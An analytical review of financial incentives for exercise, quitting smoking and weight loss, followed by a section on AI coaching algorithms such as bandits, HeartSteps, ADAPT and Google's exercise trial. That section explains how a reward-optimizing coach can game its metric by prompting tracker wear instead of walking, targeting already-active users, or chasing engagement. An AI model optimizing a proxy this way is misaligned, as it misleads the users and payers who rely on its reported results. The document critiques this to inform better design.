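The dose calculation assumes that people keep walking for five years. Payers would rather not pay for all of that time, and some schemes try to wean people off the money. Bachireddy, Joung and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Different Financial Incentive Structures on Promoting Physical Activity Among Adults*, compared payment schedules among 3,515 users of an online platform that normally paid 10 cents per 10,000 steps. For two weeks, one group earned a constant $2 per 10,000 steps. A second group's rate rose from 50 cents to $3.50, which might stop people from getting used to the reward. A third group's rate fell from $3.50 to 50 cents, which might get people started and then reduce their reliance on money. The control group stayed on 10 cents.

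The constant rate worked best, adding 307 steps a day (92 to 522), while the falling rate added 97 (15 to 179) and the rising rate had no detectable effect. Bachireddy and colleagues suggest that a constant rate is easier to remember and may feel fairer. The interval for the constant rate is more than twice as wide as the other two, although the groups were almost the same size, so a few people with very high counts may have raised its average a lot. One week after the payments ended, the constant group was still 330 steps ahead of the control group, but by the third week the difference had disappeared.

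Longer payments may have longer effects. The table compares steps with the control group in each trial.

| Programme | Length of payment | Extra steps a day while paid | Extra steps a day afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate, Bachireddy and colleagues | 2 weeks | 307 (92 to 522) | −23 (−177 to 132) in the third week |
| Cash, Finkelstein and colleagues | 6 months | 1,050 (600 to 1,490) | 500 (50 to 960) after six months |
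| Money, Fanaroff and colleagues | 12 months | 492 (140 to 844) | 328 (−50 to 706) over six months |
| Money and game, Fanaroff and colleagues | 12 months | 868 (516 to 1,220) | 576 (199 to 954) over six months |

In BE ACTIVE, only the combination of money and game had a statistically significant effect after the programme ended, once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. But the money-only group kept about two-thirds of its estimated gain, the same share as the combined group, and the game-only group kept 85%. With about 300 people in each of these groups and 151 in the control group, the trial was too small to distinguish a gain that faded from one that partly lasted. In the Singapore trial, the cash group had returned to its starting level six months after the money stopped. It was ahead of the control group only because that group had dropped below its own starting level,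 so the result is less encouraging than it looks in the table.

A smaller trial combined a game, social support and money for overweight US veterans. The combination added roughly 1,200 steps a day while it ran and 564 afterwards, though the later increase was not statistically significant (*Effect of Gamification With and Without Financial Incentives to Increase Physical Activity*).

The largest test of lasting effects was a "megastudy" in gyms. *A guide to megastudies* (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022) explains that in a megastudy, researchers test many programmes at once on one large group of people and judge them all by the same outcome. Duckworth, Milkman and a team of 30 scientists had already tested 54 four-week programmes on 61,293 members of a US gym chain. The programmes used reminders, emails and small rewards, and the most successful paid people a little extra for coming back after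 a missed workout. Scimex's *Which programs give gym-goers the biggest boost?* reports that 45% of the programmes raised weekly visits by 9 to 27% while they ran. Collins, in *Megastudy scepticism*, converts this to 0.14 to 0.40 extra visits a week, on top of an average of 1.48.

Only 8% of the programmes, or about four, had a measurable effect after the four weeks. The researchers tracked visits for another ten weeks, according to Ventura Breeze's *Physical activity*. Even if none of the programmes had a lasting effect, one or two would be expected to pass the usual 5% test as improvements by luck, and four is not many more than that. But each programme had only about 1,100 members on average, so the researchers could easily have missed small lasting effects. Four weeks of rewards worth about a dollar in total is also a weak test of whether money can build a habit.

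Some earlier experiments with more generous payments did find lasting changes, but Bachireddy and colleagues list only a handful. These include work by Charness and Gneezy in 2009 and a 2015 study of workers at a Fortune 500 company by Royer, Stehr and Sydnor. Almost all of the studies paid for gym visits instead of steps. Most ran for at least four weeks with fewer than 1,000 participants, and their rewards were worth more than twice as much per day as those on the step platform. Gym visits can also rise without any increase in exercise, as when someone who used to run in the park switches to a treadmill at the gym.

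Effects tend to shrink after a programme ends even when it didn't pay people. In the meta-analysis of exercise games, the average effect on activity fell from 0.42 standard deviations during the programmes to 0.15 about 14 weeks after they ended.

### Whether payment crowds out motivation

Some psychologists and economists think payment can do lasting harm, an effect called crowding out. On this view, a woman who enjoys her evening walk starts to think of it as a job once somebody pays her for it, and when the money stops she walks less than she did before she was paid. Any reward that worked would be followed by a drop in activity when it ended, but crowding out predicts that people who were paid will end up less active than if they had never been paid.

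The Singapore trial provides some evidence for this. Six months after the payments ended, the cash group did 23 fewer minutes of moderate-to-vigorous activity a week than the Fitbit-only group (4 to 42 fewer). Among people who were already active at the start, the gap was 42 minutes. This fits the theory, because they probably had more enjoyment to lose. In a commentary on the trial quoted in medwireNews' *Activity trackers disappoint in randomised trial*, Courtney Monroe of the University of South Carolina warned that financial incentives "might undermine or stifle" the development of inner motivation.

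The evidence is weaker than it first appears. The cash group was roughly as active as before the trial, and the 23-minute gap arose mainly because the Fitbit-only group had improved. The cash group did 15 more minutes of activity a week than the control group, but chance could explain that difference. It took almost the same number of steps as the Fitbit-only group. The 23-minute gap (p = 0.018) was also one of six pairwise comparisons among the four groups, and it would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for all six.

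Donations to charity, which might be safer than cash if cash spoils people's motivation, did not detectably add to the effect of the Fitbit at twelve months. The charity group, whose average participant raised S$320, was 32 minutes a week ahead of the control group, while the Fitbit-only group was 37 minutes ahead.

The step platform also produced mixed results. In an analysis that excluded days with very low step counts, the group paid at a rising rate took about 180 fewer steps a day than the control group in the second week after payments ended, and the group paid at a falling rate took about 210 fewer. Neither difference was significant in the main analysis, which replaced the counts on those days with each person's earlier average. By the third week, neither group took significantly fewer steps than the control group in either analysis.

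BE ACTIVE is evidence against crowding out, at least for older patients who chose their own goals. In the six months after payments ended, the paid group took an estimated 328 more steps a day than the control group, and the lower end of the interval was a shortfall of 50 steps. The lasting screening habit in Illinois is weaker evidence against crowding out, because few people probably enjoyed health screenings before they were paid, so there was little inner motivation to displace.

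If crowding out happens, it should mostly affect people who already like to exercise, whom a payer has least reason to reward. A scheme could therefore pay only people who are inactive when they join, but that would invite the same gaming of the baseline week as the Wolverhampton targets.

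## Where payment did improve health

Schemes that pay smokers to quit have produced the clearest successes of any that pay people for healthier behaviour. The evidence for weight and diabetes is thinner. Paying smokers to quit is also simpler than rewarding exercise, which requires the payer to work out how active each person was beforehand. A genuine smoker can earn the reward only by changing their behaviour, and a saliva test can check whether they have quit.

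### Paying employees to stop smoking

Volpp, Troxel and colleagues (2009), in *A Randomized, Controlled Trial of Financial Incentives for Smoking Cessation*, recruited 878 smokers who worked for General Electric. All of them received information about local programmes for quitting, and 436, chosen at random, could also earn up to $750: $100 for completing a programme, $250 for quitting within six months and $400 for staying off cigarettes for another six months.

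People who said they had quit had to give a saliva or urine sample, which a laboratory tested for cotinine. The body makes cotinine from nicotine, and it stays detectable for several days. Nicotine gum and patches also produce cotinine, so the laboratory tested people who used them for anabasine, which comes from tobacco but not from the medicines. Anyone who gave no sample counted as a smoker. This rule could favour the paid group, which had more reason to send samples, but it made little difference here. Counting everyone who claimed to have quit gives 15.1% in the paid group and 6.1% in the control group, close to the confirmed rates of 14.7% and 5.0%.

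Halpern, French and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Trial of Four Financial-Incentive Programs for Smoking Cessation*, ran a larger trial with 2,538 employees of the pharmacy company CVS Caremark and their relatives and friends. Some could earn about $800 for quitting. Others could sign a deposit contract, in which they put down $150 of their own money and got it back, plus $650, only if they quit. Each scheme had a version for individuals and one for groups of six. The two versions worked about equally well, so the table combines them. The later quit rates for this trial come from Notley, Gentry and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives for smoking cessation*, the latest Cochrane review.

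| Trial and scheme | Not smoking when payments ended | Not smoking six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Volpp and colleagues, information only | 5.0% | 3.6% |
| Volpp and colleagues, up to $750 | 14.7% | 9.4% |
| Halpern and colleagues, usual care | 6.0% | 3.4% |
| Halpern and colleagues, $800 reward | 15.7% | 8.1% |
| Halpern and colleagues, $150 deposit and $650 reward | 10.2% | 4.7% |

Payment nearly tripled the quit rate at General Electric. Later, 23 of the 64 paid quitters and 6 of the 22 unpaid ones relapsed, so some of the gain disappeared. These numbers are too small to show whether paid quitters relapse more often. At CVS Caremark, people who had been offered rewards still had a higher quit rate than the usual-care group six months after the last payment, but the deposit groups' rates were not detectably higher. Relapse at CVS Caremark was probably less common than the table suggests,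 because fewer of the people who said they had quit sent in a sample once no money depended on it.

A clean sample shows only that someone has avoided tobacco for a few days, so a smoker could pass by stopping just before the test. Notley and colleagues describe a check for this in a British trial with pregnant smokers. Researchers tested leftover blood from routine care for some of the women who had passed the study's own test. The results confirmed that 14 of 18 women in the paid group and 4 of 5 in the control group weren't smoking. A few women may therefore have passed while still smoking, but apparently at about the same rate in both groups.

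Non-smokers could also enrol and collect the money. Halpern and colleagues asked 150 participants for a sample at the start. Nine of the 150 (6%) sent samples that showed no sign of smoking, and 21 sent nothing. The quit rate under usual care was also 6%, so some of the quitters in the table may have hardly smoked before the trial. Random assignment spreads such people evenly across the groups, and they don't affect the difference between groups if they are equally likely to send samples with or without the offer of $800. The researchers repeated their analysis assuming that up to 20% of participants were non-smokers, and the estimates barely changed.

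Across the 39 trials that Notley and colleagues pooled, people offered rewards were 1.52 times as likely to quit smoking as people in control groups (95% interval 1.33 to 1.74). In the 32 trials where the last check came after payments had ended, the ratio was 1.46 (1.23 to 1.73). Overall, rewards led to about three more quitters per 100 people, a smaller gain than at General Electric or CVS Caremark. Among pregnant women, whose babies also benefit when they quit, the ratio was higher, at 2.13 (1.58 to 2.86).

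### The few who accept a deposit

Among CVS Caremark participants, 90% of smokers offered a reward for quitting accepted it, but only 13.7% of those offered a deposit scheme did. Of those who accepted, 52.3% with a deposit quit for six months, compared with 17.1% with a reward. This threefold difference excludes the smokers who declined, who were most of those offered a deposit.

The next table applies these rates to 1,000 smokers offered each scheme.

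| | Rewards | Deposits |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the offer | 900 | 137 |
| Accept and quit | 154 | 72 |
| Decline and quit | 3 | 30 |
| All who quit | 157 | 102 |
| Would have quit with usual care | 60 | 60 |
| Extra quitters | 97 | 42 |

Rewards produce more than twice as many extra quitters, even though each person who accepts one is much less likely to succeed.

Selection explains part of the deposit scheme's high success rate. Dividing the 42 extra quitters by the 137 people who accepted gives a participation effect of about 31 percentage points, as in the Illinois calculation, provided that the offer did nothing for those who declined. Halpern and colleagues estimate 30.8 points (11.0 to 50.6). If 52.3% of these people quit and the deposit accounts for 30.8 points, then 21.5% would have quit with usual care alone. Among the people who declined, only about 3.5% quit. The gap between the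 two groups therefore divides up as follows:

48.8 points observed = 30.8 from the deposit + 18.0 from selection

So the deposit did help the people who took it. It just did nothing for the 86% who turned it down.

Whether deposits motivate people more than rewards is harder to establish, because the two schemes attracted very different groups. Halpern and colleagues estimate that, among smokers who would accept either, deposits raise the quit rate by 13.2 percentage points more than rewards do (3.1 to 22.8). The unadjusted gap was 35 points. Their estimate assumes that the odds of quitting are about nine times higher for people willing to risk a deposit than for people who would accept only a reward. Their data are also compatible with a ratio of 23, which would shrink the advantage to 6.4 points, a difference that chance could explain.

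Halpern, French and colleagues later analysed who had accepted the offers in the same trial, in *Heterogeneity in the Effects of Reward- and Deposit-based Financial Incentives*. Smokers were more likely to put down a deposit if they had been to college, had spare money and planned to quit within 30 days. People who often failed to pay their bills were less willing to accept a deposit, relative to a reward, but deposits seemed to work especially well for them. The evidence for that last result is weak (p = 0.08, from one of many comparisons), but if it is right, requiring money upfront excludes some of the smokers whom a deposit would help most.

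The payer also rewards the 60 people who would have quit anyway. At $800 for each of 157 quitters, the scheme costs about $126,000, or $1,300 for each extra quitter. That could still be worthwhile for an employer. Halpern and colleagues cite an estimate that employing a smoker costs $5,816 a year more than employing a non-smoker. If half of the extra quitters relapse and the others each save the employer only half of that $5,816, the savings would still roughly cover the rewards in a year.

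### Offering money to every smoker

Everyone in these two trials had volunteered. Volpp and colleagues warn that smokers who sign up for such a study may be more likely to quit than other smokers, with or without the money, so the results may not apply to a whole workforce.

LDI's *A Pragmatic Trial of E-Cigarettes, Incentives, and Drugs for Smoking Cessation* (2018), a brief from Halpern and Volpp's institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes their trial of ways to help smokers quit at 54 companies that used Vitality's wellness programme. The researchers enrolled every eligible smoker who didn't opt out, and 125 of 6,131 opted out. Blood or urine samples confirmed that people had stopped for six months. The quit rates were 0.1% with usual care, 0.5% with free medicines and other aids to quitting, and 1.0% with free e-cigarettes. Adding $600 in rewards to the free aids raised the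 rate to 2.0%. The rate was 2.9% when the researchers provided the free aids, put $600 into an account for each person and took money out for missed targets.

People in that last group did not have to risk their own money, which had been the main obstacle to deposits at CVS Caremark. Their quit rate was slightly higher than with ordinary rewards, but the difference could be due to chance.

Compared with free aids alone, the rewards quadrupled the quit rate, but that meant only 15 extra quitters for every 1,000 smokers. The CVS Caremark rewards, worth $200 more, produced 97 extra quitters per 1,000 volunteers. Only 19.8% of the smokers at the 54 companies ever logged into the trial's website, and those who did were better educated and more motivated to quit. Among them, 9.5% of the reward group quit, compared with 2.9% of those offered only free aids. This comparison is less reliable than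 the one between everyone enrolled, because the prospect of $600 may have led different kinds of people to log in.

A payer could describe the same rewards as helping 9.5% of users to quit, or 2%. The higher figure is more useful to a motivated smoker judging her own chances, but the lower one better predicts the result across a workforce.

### Paying men to lose weight

The Game of Stones trial paid for weight loss rather than for diet or exercise. It recruited 585 men with obesity in Belfast, Bristol and Glasgow, with publicity aimed at disadvantaged areas. According to *Secondary analysis of the Game of Stones trial for men with obesity*, one group received daily text messages for a year and began with £400 that could be taken away. They kept all of it only if they were 5% below their starting weight at three months and 10% below it at both six and twelve months. A second group received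 the texts without the money, and a third waited a year for a shorter course of texts.

A man who weighed 120 kg at the start had to reach 114 kg and then 108 kg. He could cheat by drinking a litre of water before his first weigh-in, but that would account for only 1 kg of the 12 he needed to lose. *Text messaging with or without financial incentives versus a waitlist control* reports that fieldworkers weighed the men using standard procedures and that the researchers followed them for 24 months, a year beyond the last payment.

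*Men's experiences of multiple long-term conditions and/or disability* concludes that the texts are effective "with or without financial incentives". A payer can measure what the £400 adds by comparing the paid group with the group that got only texts. A comparison with the waiting list would also include the effect of the texts. The paper also notes that health services would have to decide how such a scheme fits alongside GLP-1 drugs, which can produce substantial weight loss.

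### Paying people with diabetes to walk

The evidence that paid walking can improve health comes mainly from India, where Aggarwal, Dizon-Ross and Zucker tested payments for people with diabetes or high blood sugar. According to VoxDev, they recruited nearly 3,200 people through public screening camps and gave the paid groups pedometers. For twelve weeks, these participants could earn mobile phone credit on days they walked at least 10,000 steps. The basic payment was 20 rupees (about 33 US cents), so someone who met the target every day would earn about $28.

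The payments increased daily steps by about 20%. *Incentive Design*, an earlier version of the paper by Aggarwal and Dizon-Ross, reports a gain of about 1,300 steps a day, or 13 minutes of brisk walking. The share of days on which people reached 10,000 steps rose from roughly 30% to 50%. People were still walking more in the three months after the payments ended.

Some of the contracts paid only if a person reached the target on a minimum number of days. If the minimum is four days a week, someone who walks on Monday earns nothing yet but moves closer to a payment for the whole week. Aggarwal and colleagues predicted that this rule would suit impatient people, who tend to think that walking tomorrow will be less trouble than walking today. Monday's walk looks worthwhile because it makes Tuesday's more valuable, and by Thursday the person would lose too much by stopping. The results supported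 the prediction. Paying people more frequently made no difference.

Blood sugar improved, and so did an index of health risks that included blood sugar and body mass index. J-PAL's *Stepping Up to Combat Urban Diabetes* calls the index's improvement of 0.05 standard deviations moderate, but it is small, enough to move a person from the middle of the group to being healthier than about 52% of it. Mental health improved by 0.1 standard deviations.

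An effect of 0.05 is also hard to distinguish from chance. In a simple comparison of two groups of 1,600 people each, the standard error would be about 0.035, so the estimate would be only 1.4 standard errors from zero. Adjusting for people's health at the start can make the estimate more precise, but the evidence is still much weaker than that from the smoking trials, and part of it comes from random blood sugar readings instead of HbA1c.

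### What the successes have in common

Four features might explain why these schemes worked when many others didn't: the rewarded result is hard to fake, it is closely tied to health, the participants start at high risk, and the reward is large. None of these guarantees success, and the Indian trial lacked at least two.

Chemical tests stop payers from rewarding false claims of quitting, but they don't make quitting easier. Notley and colleagues include a 2017 trial that tested the breath and saliva of smokers in treatment for drug or alcohol problems. After a year, 3.7% of those paid for abstinence had quit, compared with 1.8% of those who received vouchers whether or not they abstained, a difference that chance could explain. Across nine trials with such patients, the quit rate among those paid to quit was 1.22 times the rate in the comparison groups, with a confidence interval from 0.82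 to 1.82. It therefore remains uncertain whether payment helps these patients, who have a great deal to gain from quitting.

The review *Vaping cessation interventions* describes a similarly disappointing trial, reported by Kendzor and colleagues in 2024. The 320 smokers, all of low socioeconomic status, received counselling and medication. Paying some of them for abstinence made no significant difference at 26 weeks. Anderson, Horn and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Combined Financial Incentives and Deposit Contract Intervention for Smoking Cessation*, tested payments with 311 smokers covered by Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. Some could put the payments they earned into a deposit contract. The odds of quitting were 2.82 times as high with payment, but the interval ran from 0.61 to 12.97, so the payments might have had no benefit or a very large one.

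Paying for behaviour closely tied to health doesn't help if the payment fails to change that behaviour. The HeartStrong patients could win money for taking drugs known to work, but they hardly took more of them. The Indian trial paid for steps, which can be faked and are only loosely related to health, but still found some improvement. Its participants had more room to improve than the office workers in Singapore, who walked almost as many extra steps without a detectable benefit. However, the patients in Hong Kong also had diabetes, and their blood sugar didn't detectably change either. That trial was small and could easily have missed an effect like the one in India.

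The evidence on whether larger rewards work better is mixed. Volpp and colleagues thought that earlier workplace trials might have failed because some paid as little as $10. In a Hong Kong smoking contest with small prizes, 3.9% of people told about the prizes quit, compared with 4.5% of the control group. Notley and colleagues describe this trial as showing a benefit, which their figures contradict. When they compared trials with total rewards from $45 to $1,185, they found no relationship between the amount and the effect. Such comparisons are crude, since $50 means more to a factory worker in Thailand than to an office worker in the US. A trial at workplaces around Bangkok compared amounts directly. After a year, 21.7% of workers offered $40 had quit, compared with 14.6% of those offered $20 and 9.5% of the control group.

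Payments may work better when people get them only if they succeed. In three small trials with pregnant smokers, 22 of the 118 women who were paid only for confirmed abstinence had quit at the last check, compared with 4 of the 107 who received guaranteed payments. The pooled confidence interval just includes no difference.

Notley and colleagues suggest that rewards help people through the first weeks or months of quitting smoking, which are the hardest, and that the risk of relapse falls after that. This could explain why the benefit lasts after the payments end. An extra half-hour walk, by contrast, still takes half an hour a year later. If this explanation is right, temporary payments should work best for changes that are hard to start but become easier to maintain.

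## AI coaches that learn what moves a metric

A scheme that pays smokers to quit usually offers everyone the same fixed terms, while an optimizer changes how it treats each person as results come in. In a coaching app, the optimizer checks the person's current state, such as their location and recent step count, and then chooses a message or sends nothing. It receives a reward calculated from what the phone or tracker records next, and uses it to update its predictions. This cycle sometimes repeats several times a day, and any flaw in the reward can affect every message the app sends.

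### How a bandit learns

The simplest optimizer of this kind is a bandit, named after the slot machine. A gambler facing several machines has to find out which one pays best without wasting too much money on the others. For each option, the algorithm keeps an estimate, Q, of the average reward. When it has chosen an option for the nth time and received a reward r, it updates the estimate:

new Q = old Q + (r − old Q) ÷ n

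It usually chooses the option with the highest Q, but perhaps one time in five it picks at random.

An app might either suggest a walk at 5 pm or send nothing, with a reward equal to the person's steps in the next 30 minutes. It tries each option once, then chooses whichever has the higher estimated reward.

| Day | Choice | Steps in the next 30 minutes | Q for the suggestion | Q for sending nothing |
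|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suggestion | 400 | 400 | – |
| 2 | Nothing | 250 | 400 | 250 |
| 3 | Suggestion | 120 | 260 | 250 |
| 4 | Suggestion | 140 | 220 | 250 |

On day 5 the app sends nothing, unless it is picking at random. This could be a mistake, because the estimate for sending nothing comes from a single afternoon. Without the random picks, the app would never suggest another walk as long as the person still averaged more than 220 steps an afternoon.

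A contextual bandit, which Google used in its exercise trial, makes a different prediction for each state. It might learn that the suggestion works on dry days but not on wet ones. An ordinary bandit, contextual or not, counts only the reward that follows the current choice. Fuller reinforcement learning also counts the rewards expected later, so it can hold back a message today if sending it would make next week's messages less effective.

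### HeartSteps and the next 30 minutes

*Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes an early system for people with mildly raised blood pressure that used almost the same reward as the example. Five times a day, the app decided whether to suggest some activity, taking into account the person's location, the temperature, their recent steps and how many suggestions they had already received. It never sent a suggestion if the sensors indicated that the person might be driving.

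The reward was the logarithm of the number of steps taken in the next 30 minutes. Going from 100 steps to 200 raises the reward as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so a few long walks can't dominate what the algorithm learns.

HeartSteps used a method called Thompson sampling to decide whether to send a suggestion. It kept a range of plausible values for the extra reward that a suggestion would bring, and calculated the probability that this reward outweighed the future downside of bothering the person. It then sent the suggestion with that probability, kept between 10% and 80%, rather than always choosing the option with the highest estimate.

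The future cost depended on a running total that Liao and colleagues call the "dosage":

new dosage = 0.95 × old dosage + 1 (if the person has received a suggestion since the last decision)

With five decisions a day, a suggestion counts for 1 in the total at first, 0.77 after a day and 0.17 after a week. The researchers added this feature because, in an earlier 42-day study of 37 people, suggestions had less effect the longer someone had taken part.

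To get a first impression of the new system, the researchers compared eight pilot participants' steps before and after they installed the app. They averaged each person's steps in the half-hour after each decision time, first for the initial week, when people only wore a tracker, and then for the weeks with the app. Seven of the eight averages rose, by between 57 and 243 steps, and one fell by 38. The average gain was 125 steps.

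This comparison can't show that the algorithm helped anyone, because there was no control group. The app also included weekly planning exercises and sent separate messages to people who had been sitting for a long time, and either could have raised the count. The baseline was only one week, so a cold or a busy week at work could have distorted it. Even if all eight became more active, they might also have done so if the suggestions had been sent at random.

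A later trial, *Bloom* (2025), shows that such a rise can mislead. It tested an activity coach built on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and found no evidence that the coach increased walking. Over four weeks, people walked about 1,680 more steps a day than at baseline, but the control group, who also made activity plans, improved as well. The group with the AI coach gained an estimated 692 fewer steps than the control group, with a standard error of 432.

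HeartSteps had a better test built in. Whether the app sent a suggestion was partly random, so researchers could compare the half-hours after a suggestion with similar half-hours when it didn't send one. A study that randomizes every such decision is called a micro-randomized trial. It can show whether a suggestion gets people moving soon afterwards, but not whether they are more active months later.

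The pilot also showed how slowly the algorithm could react. One participant responded strongly at first, then less and less from about 10 July, but the app didn't start cutting back its suggestions until about 16 July. For another participant, the estimated benefit of a suggestion fell below zero, yet the app still sent one 20 to 40% of the time.

### How a reward repeats old mistakes

A reward based on step counts can mistake a walk taken earlier than planned for an extra one. If a suggestion at 5 pm prompts a man to take his usual 6 pm walk immediately, a reward that counts steps over the next 30 minutes might rise by 2,000 while his total for the day stays the same. Google's reward covered 24 hours, which solves this problem, but it would still count a walk brought forward from the next day as a gain.

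Programmers could lengthen the period further, but then the algorithm gets fewer rewards to learn from. In 90 days, HeartSteps could collect 450 half-hour rewards from each person, but only about 13 weekly ones.

The reward can also depend on how much people wear their trackers. Suppose one message gets a woman to walk 300 extra steps, and another reminds her to put on her watch, which then records 1,000 steps she would have taken anyway. A bandit rewarded for recorded steps will learn to send the second message.

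Google's trial had only a weak safeguard against this. Lee and colleagues analysed people who took at least 500 steps on at least seven days in each month, treating 500 steps as a sign that someone had worn the tracker for much of the day. But a person can take 500 steps in about five minutes. The researchers suggest measuring wear time directly. The groups whose messages were not chosen by the algorithm also got a daily reminder from their Fitbit app. Longer wear could therefore explain the algorithm's advantage over them only if its messages increased wear more than theirs did.

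When an algorithm compares different people, it can favour those who would score well without a message. For example, an app might have two users but be able to send only one message at 5 pm. One user walks her dog at that time and records 2,000 steps with or without a message. The other takes 100 steps without a message and 400 with one. An algorithm that maximizes the steps recorded after a message will choose the dog walker, although only the other user would walk more because of it.

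HeartSteps avoided this error by estimating the difference between sending a suggestion and sending nothing. Google's algorithm compared each person's steps with their own earlier steps, which also helps, but everyone in its group got one message every day, so it had no days without messages to learn from. It could compare how much people walked after different messages, but not whether a particular person would have been better off with none.

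A reward based on engagement, such as whether someone opens a message, makes the problem worse. The *NudgeRank* figures suggest that an algorithm that targets people who open messages will tend to select those who are already active.

### A 2026 design that rewards liking exercise

One way to avoid short-lived bursts of activity is to reward the algorithm for something that might last. Liu, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance*, describe an algorithm that 75 people would use for 36 weeks in ADAPT, a trial planned to start in autumn 2026. The algorithm decides twice a day, Monday to Saturday, whether to send an activity suggestion. Its reward is a weekly score from a 12-question survey about how the person feels about being physically active. People with more positive feelings about exercise have tended to do more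 of it later.

All 12 of a week's decisions share one score, so the algorithm has to estimate which of them contributed to it. It uses data collected earlier, including steps in the four hours after each decision and how much people expect to enjoy being active that day. When someone skips the survey, the algorithm estimates the missing score from a shorter survey or from the same earlier data. In those weeks the reward depends partly on recorded steps, so how much people wear the tracker and brief bursts of activity could still affect it.

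Liu and colleagues also model the harm that too many suggestions can do. A suggestion might make exercise more enjoyable this week but also make the app seem less useful. The person then opens the app less, wears the tracker less and skips surveys, and may feel worse about exercise in later weeks.

In one version of the algorithm, the reward includes an early warning of this:

reward = feelings score + γ × new usefulness − old usefulness

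Usefulness is an estimate of how useful the person finds the app, and γ sets how much later weeks count. If γ is 1, the extra term adds 1 to the reward when usefulness rises from 3 to 4 and subtracts 1 when it falls back to 3. The algorithm can't accumulate reward by repeatedly raising and lowering usefulness, so the term speeds up learning without giving the algorithm a new goal.

This design's weakness is that the reward is self-reported. A cheerful message shortly before the survey might improve someone's answers without making them more active, and participants may say they enjoy exercise because they can tell the app is meant to make them enjoy it. The link between enjoyment and later exercise could also run the other way, since fit people probably find exercise more pleasant. ADAPT has no results yet, and a higher enjoyment score would be worth little to a payer unless participants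 also stayed more active.

### What learning added in Google's trial

The earlier trials of learning algorithms for exercise that Lee and colleagues list typically had fewer than 100 participants, while this trial analysed 7,711 people. It can also separate the effect of the algorithm's learning from the effect of getting messages at all, because another group received messages picked at random from the same collection.

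In the first month, random messages added 78 steps a day compared with no messages, a difference that chance could easily explain. The algorithm's messages added 218 more steps a day than the random ones, with a 95% interval from about 64 to 372. By the second month, this advantage shrank to 147 steps, with an interval from about 15 fewer to 309 more.

The researchers had chosen four main tests, including the second-month comparison with random messages. These did not include the two-month comparison between the algorithm's messages and no messages, which gave a gain of 210 steps (p = 0.012). A medical journal published the trial in November 2026 as *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*. The abstract of the version accepted that August reports the 210-step gain for the main two-month outcome but omits that none of the four main tests was significant. Lee and colleagues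 state this plainly in the discussion section of the 2025 version and suggest that the effects may not last long.

Compared with random selection, the algorithm sent 10% more messages about people's ability to exercise and 7% more in the afternoon instead of the morning. Participants also rated the messages about ability highly. They disliked many of the messages about physical opportunities, some of which wrongly assumed that they had pavements or stairs nearby. The group whose messages depended on an initial survey got the most of these, which may be one reason the survey didn't help.

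Satisfaction was a poor guide to the messages' effect. In the exit survey, 78% of those who got the algorithm's messages said they would recommend them to friends, but so did 49% of the control group, who had never received any. Only 28% of participants answered the survey.

### An AI coach against human coaches

Google measured steps, whereas Mathioudakis, Lalani and colleagues (2025) measured weight and blood sugar in *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program*. They recruited 368 overweight or obese adults with prediabetes (blood sugar that is raised but below the level for diabetes) for a trial in Maryland and Pennsylvania. They referred half to a 12-month programme run entirely by AI through an app and a connected scale, and half to a similar programme with remote human coaches.

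Participants succeeded if they kept their HbA1c below 6.5% throughout the year and did at least one of the following: lost 5% of their weight, lost 4% and exercised for 150 minutes a week, or lowered their HbA1c by 0.2 percentage points. In the AI group, 31.7% succeeded, compared with 31.9% in the human-led group.

The trial tested whether the AI programme was "noninferior" to human coaching, meaning not worse by more than a margin set in advance. The margin was 15 percentage points, which is generous when only 32% succeed with human coaches, because an AI programme with about half that success rate (17%) would have been just within it. The result was better than required, since the confidence limit rules out a shortfall of more than 8.2 points.

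The algorithm used reinforcement learning and no language model. Shaywitz (2025), in *The Outsized Significance of A New Study of AI in Diabetes Prevention*, quotes the researchers as saying that it learned which prompts, timing and content "elicited greater user engagement". Engagement was higher in the AI group. *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk*, a systematic review, reports that 63.9% of that group completed the programme, compared with 50.3% of the human-led group. That is 24 more people, yet the AI group had one fewer clinical success. Paying for completions would have made an AI vendor look clearly better than the human coaches, even though their clinical results were about the same.

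Shaywitz infers that human coaches were slightly more effective with the people they reached, because only 83% of their group started the programme, compared with 93% of the AI group. If everyone who succeeded had also started, the success rates among starters were 39% with human coaches and 34% with AI. But selection could explain this difference. If the app is easier to start, it will attract some less motivated people who would never have arranged to speak to a coach, lowering its success rate among starters.

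Every participant in the trial was assigned a programme, so the trial can't show how many people would have succeeded without one. This matters most for blood sugar. Among participants who started with HbA1c in the prediabetes range, 26.9% in each group achieved the 0.2-point reduction. A fall that small can result from ordinary variation between tests, and regression to the mean makes it more likely in people recruited because of a high reading. The results would also have been equal if neither programme had any effect.

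Earlier evidence makes that unlikely, though. In the original Diabetes Prevention Program, intensive coaching reduced new cases of diabetes by 58% over three years compared with a placebo, and Shaywitz writes that later versions usually achieve about half as much. If the remote coaches in this trial were about as good as those in the later versions, an AI programme that matched them would provide a real benefit, probably at a lower cost.

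### Twin Health's larger result

A smaller trial did include people without a programme, and its results were much stronger. Cleveland Clinic's *Randomized Clinical Trial Demonstrates AI-Supported Coaching Program Improved Outcomes* describes a trial of 150 people with type 2 diabetes, 100 of whom received a commercial system from the California company Twin Health. After a year, 71% of those 100 had an HbA1c below 6.5% while taking no glucose-lowering drug except metformin, compared with 2.4% of those receiving usual care.

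The software predicted how each person's blood sugar would respond to particular foods and marked them green, orange or red. But the participants got much more than software:

- a continuous glucose monitor, a smartwatch, a smart scale and a blood pressure meter
- human coaches, who chatted with them daily for the first ten days and later as needed, and held six video calls over the year
- clinicians who supervised changes to their medicines, including stopping them.

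Under the third item, someone in usual care with an HbA1c of 6.3% who was still taking another diabetes drug counted as a failure, despite having well-controlled blood sugar. The headline figures of 71% and 2.4% therefore partly reflect which patients had help to come off their drugs. Coming off them isn't always an advantage, because some of these drugs also protect the heart and kidneys.

HbA1c and weight are easier to interpret. HbA1c fell by 1.3 percentage points in the Twin Health group and 0.3 with usual care. Weight fell by 8.6% in the Twin Health group and 4.6% with usual care. The HbA1c result is more impressive because the share of the Twin Health group taking GLP-1 drugs, which also lower blood sugar, fell from 41% to 6%.

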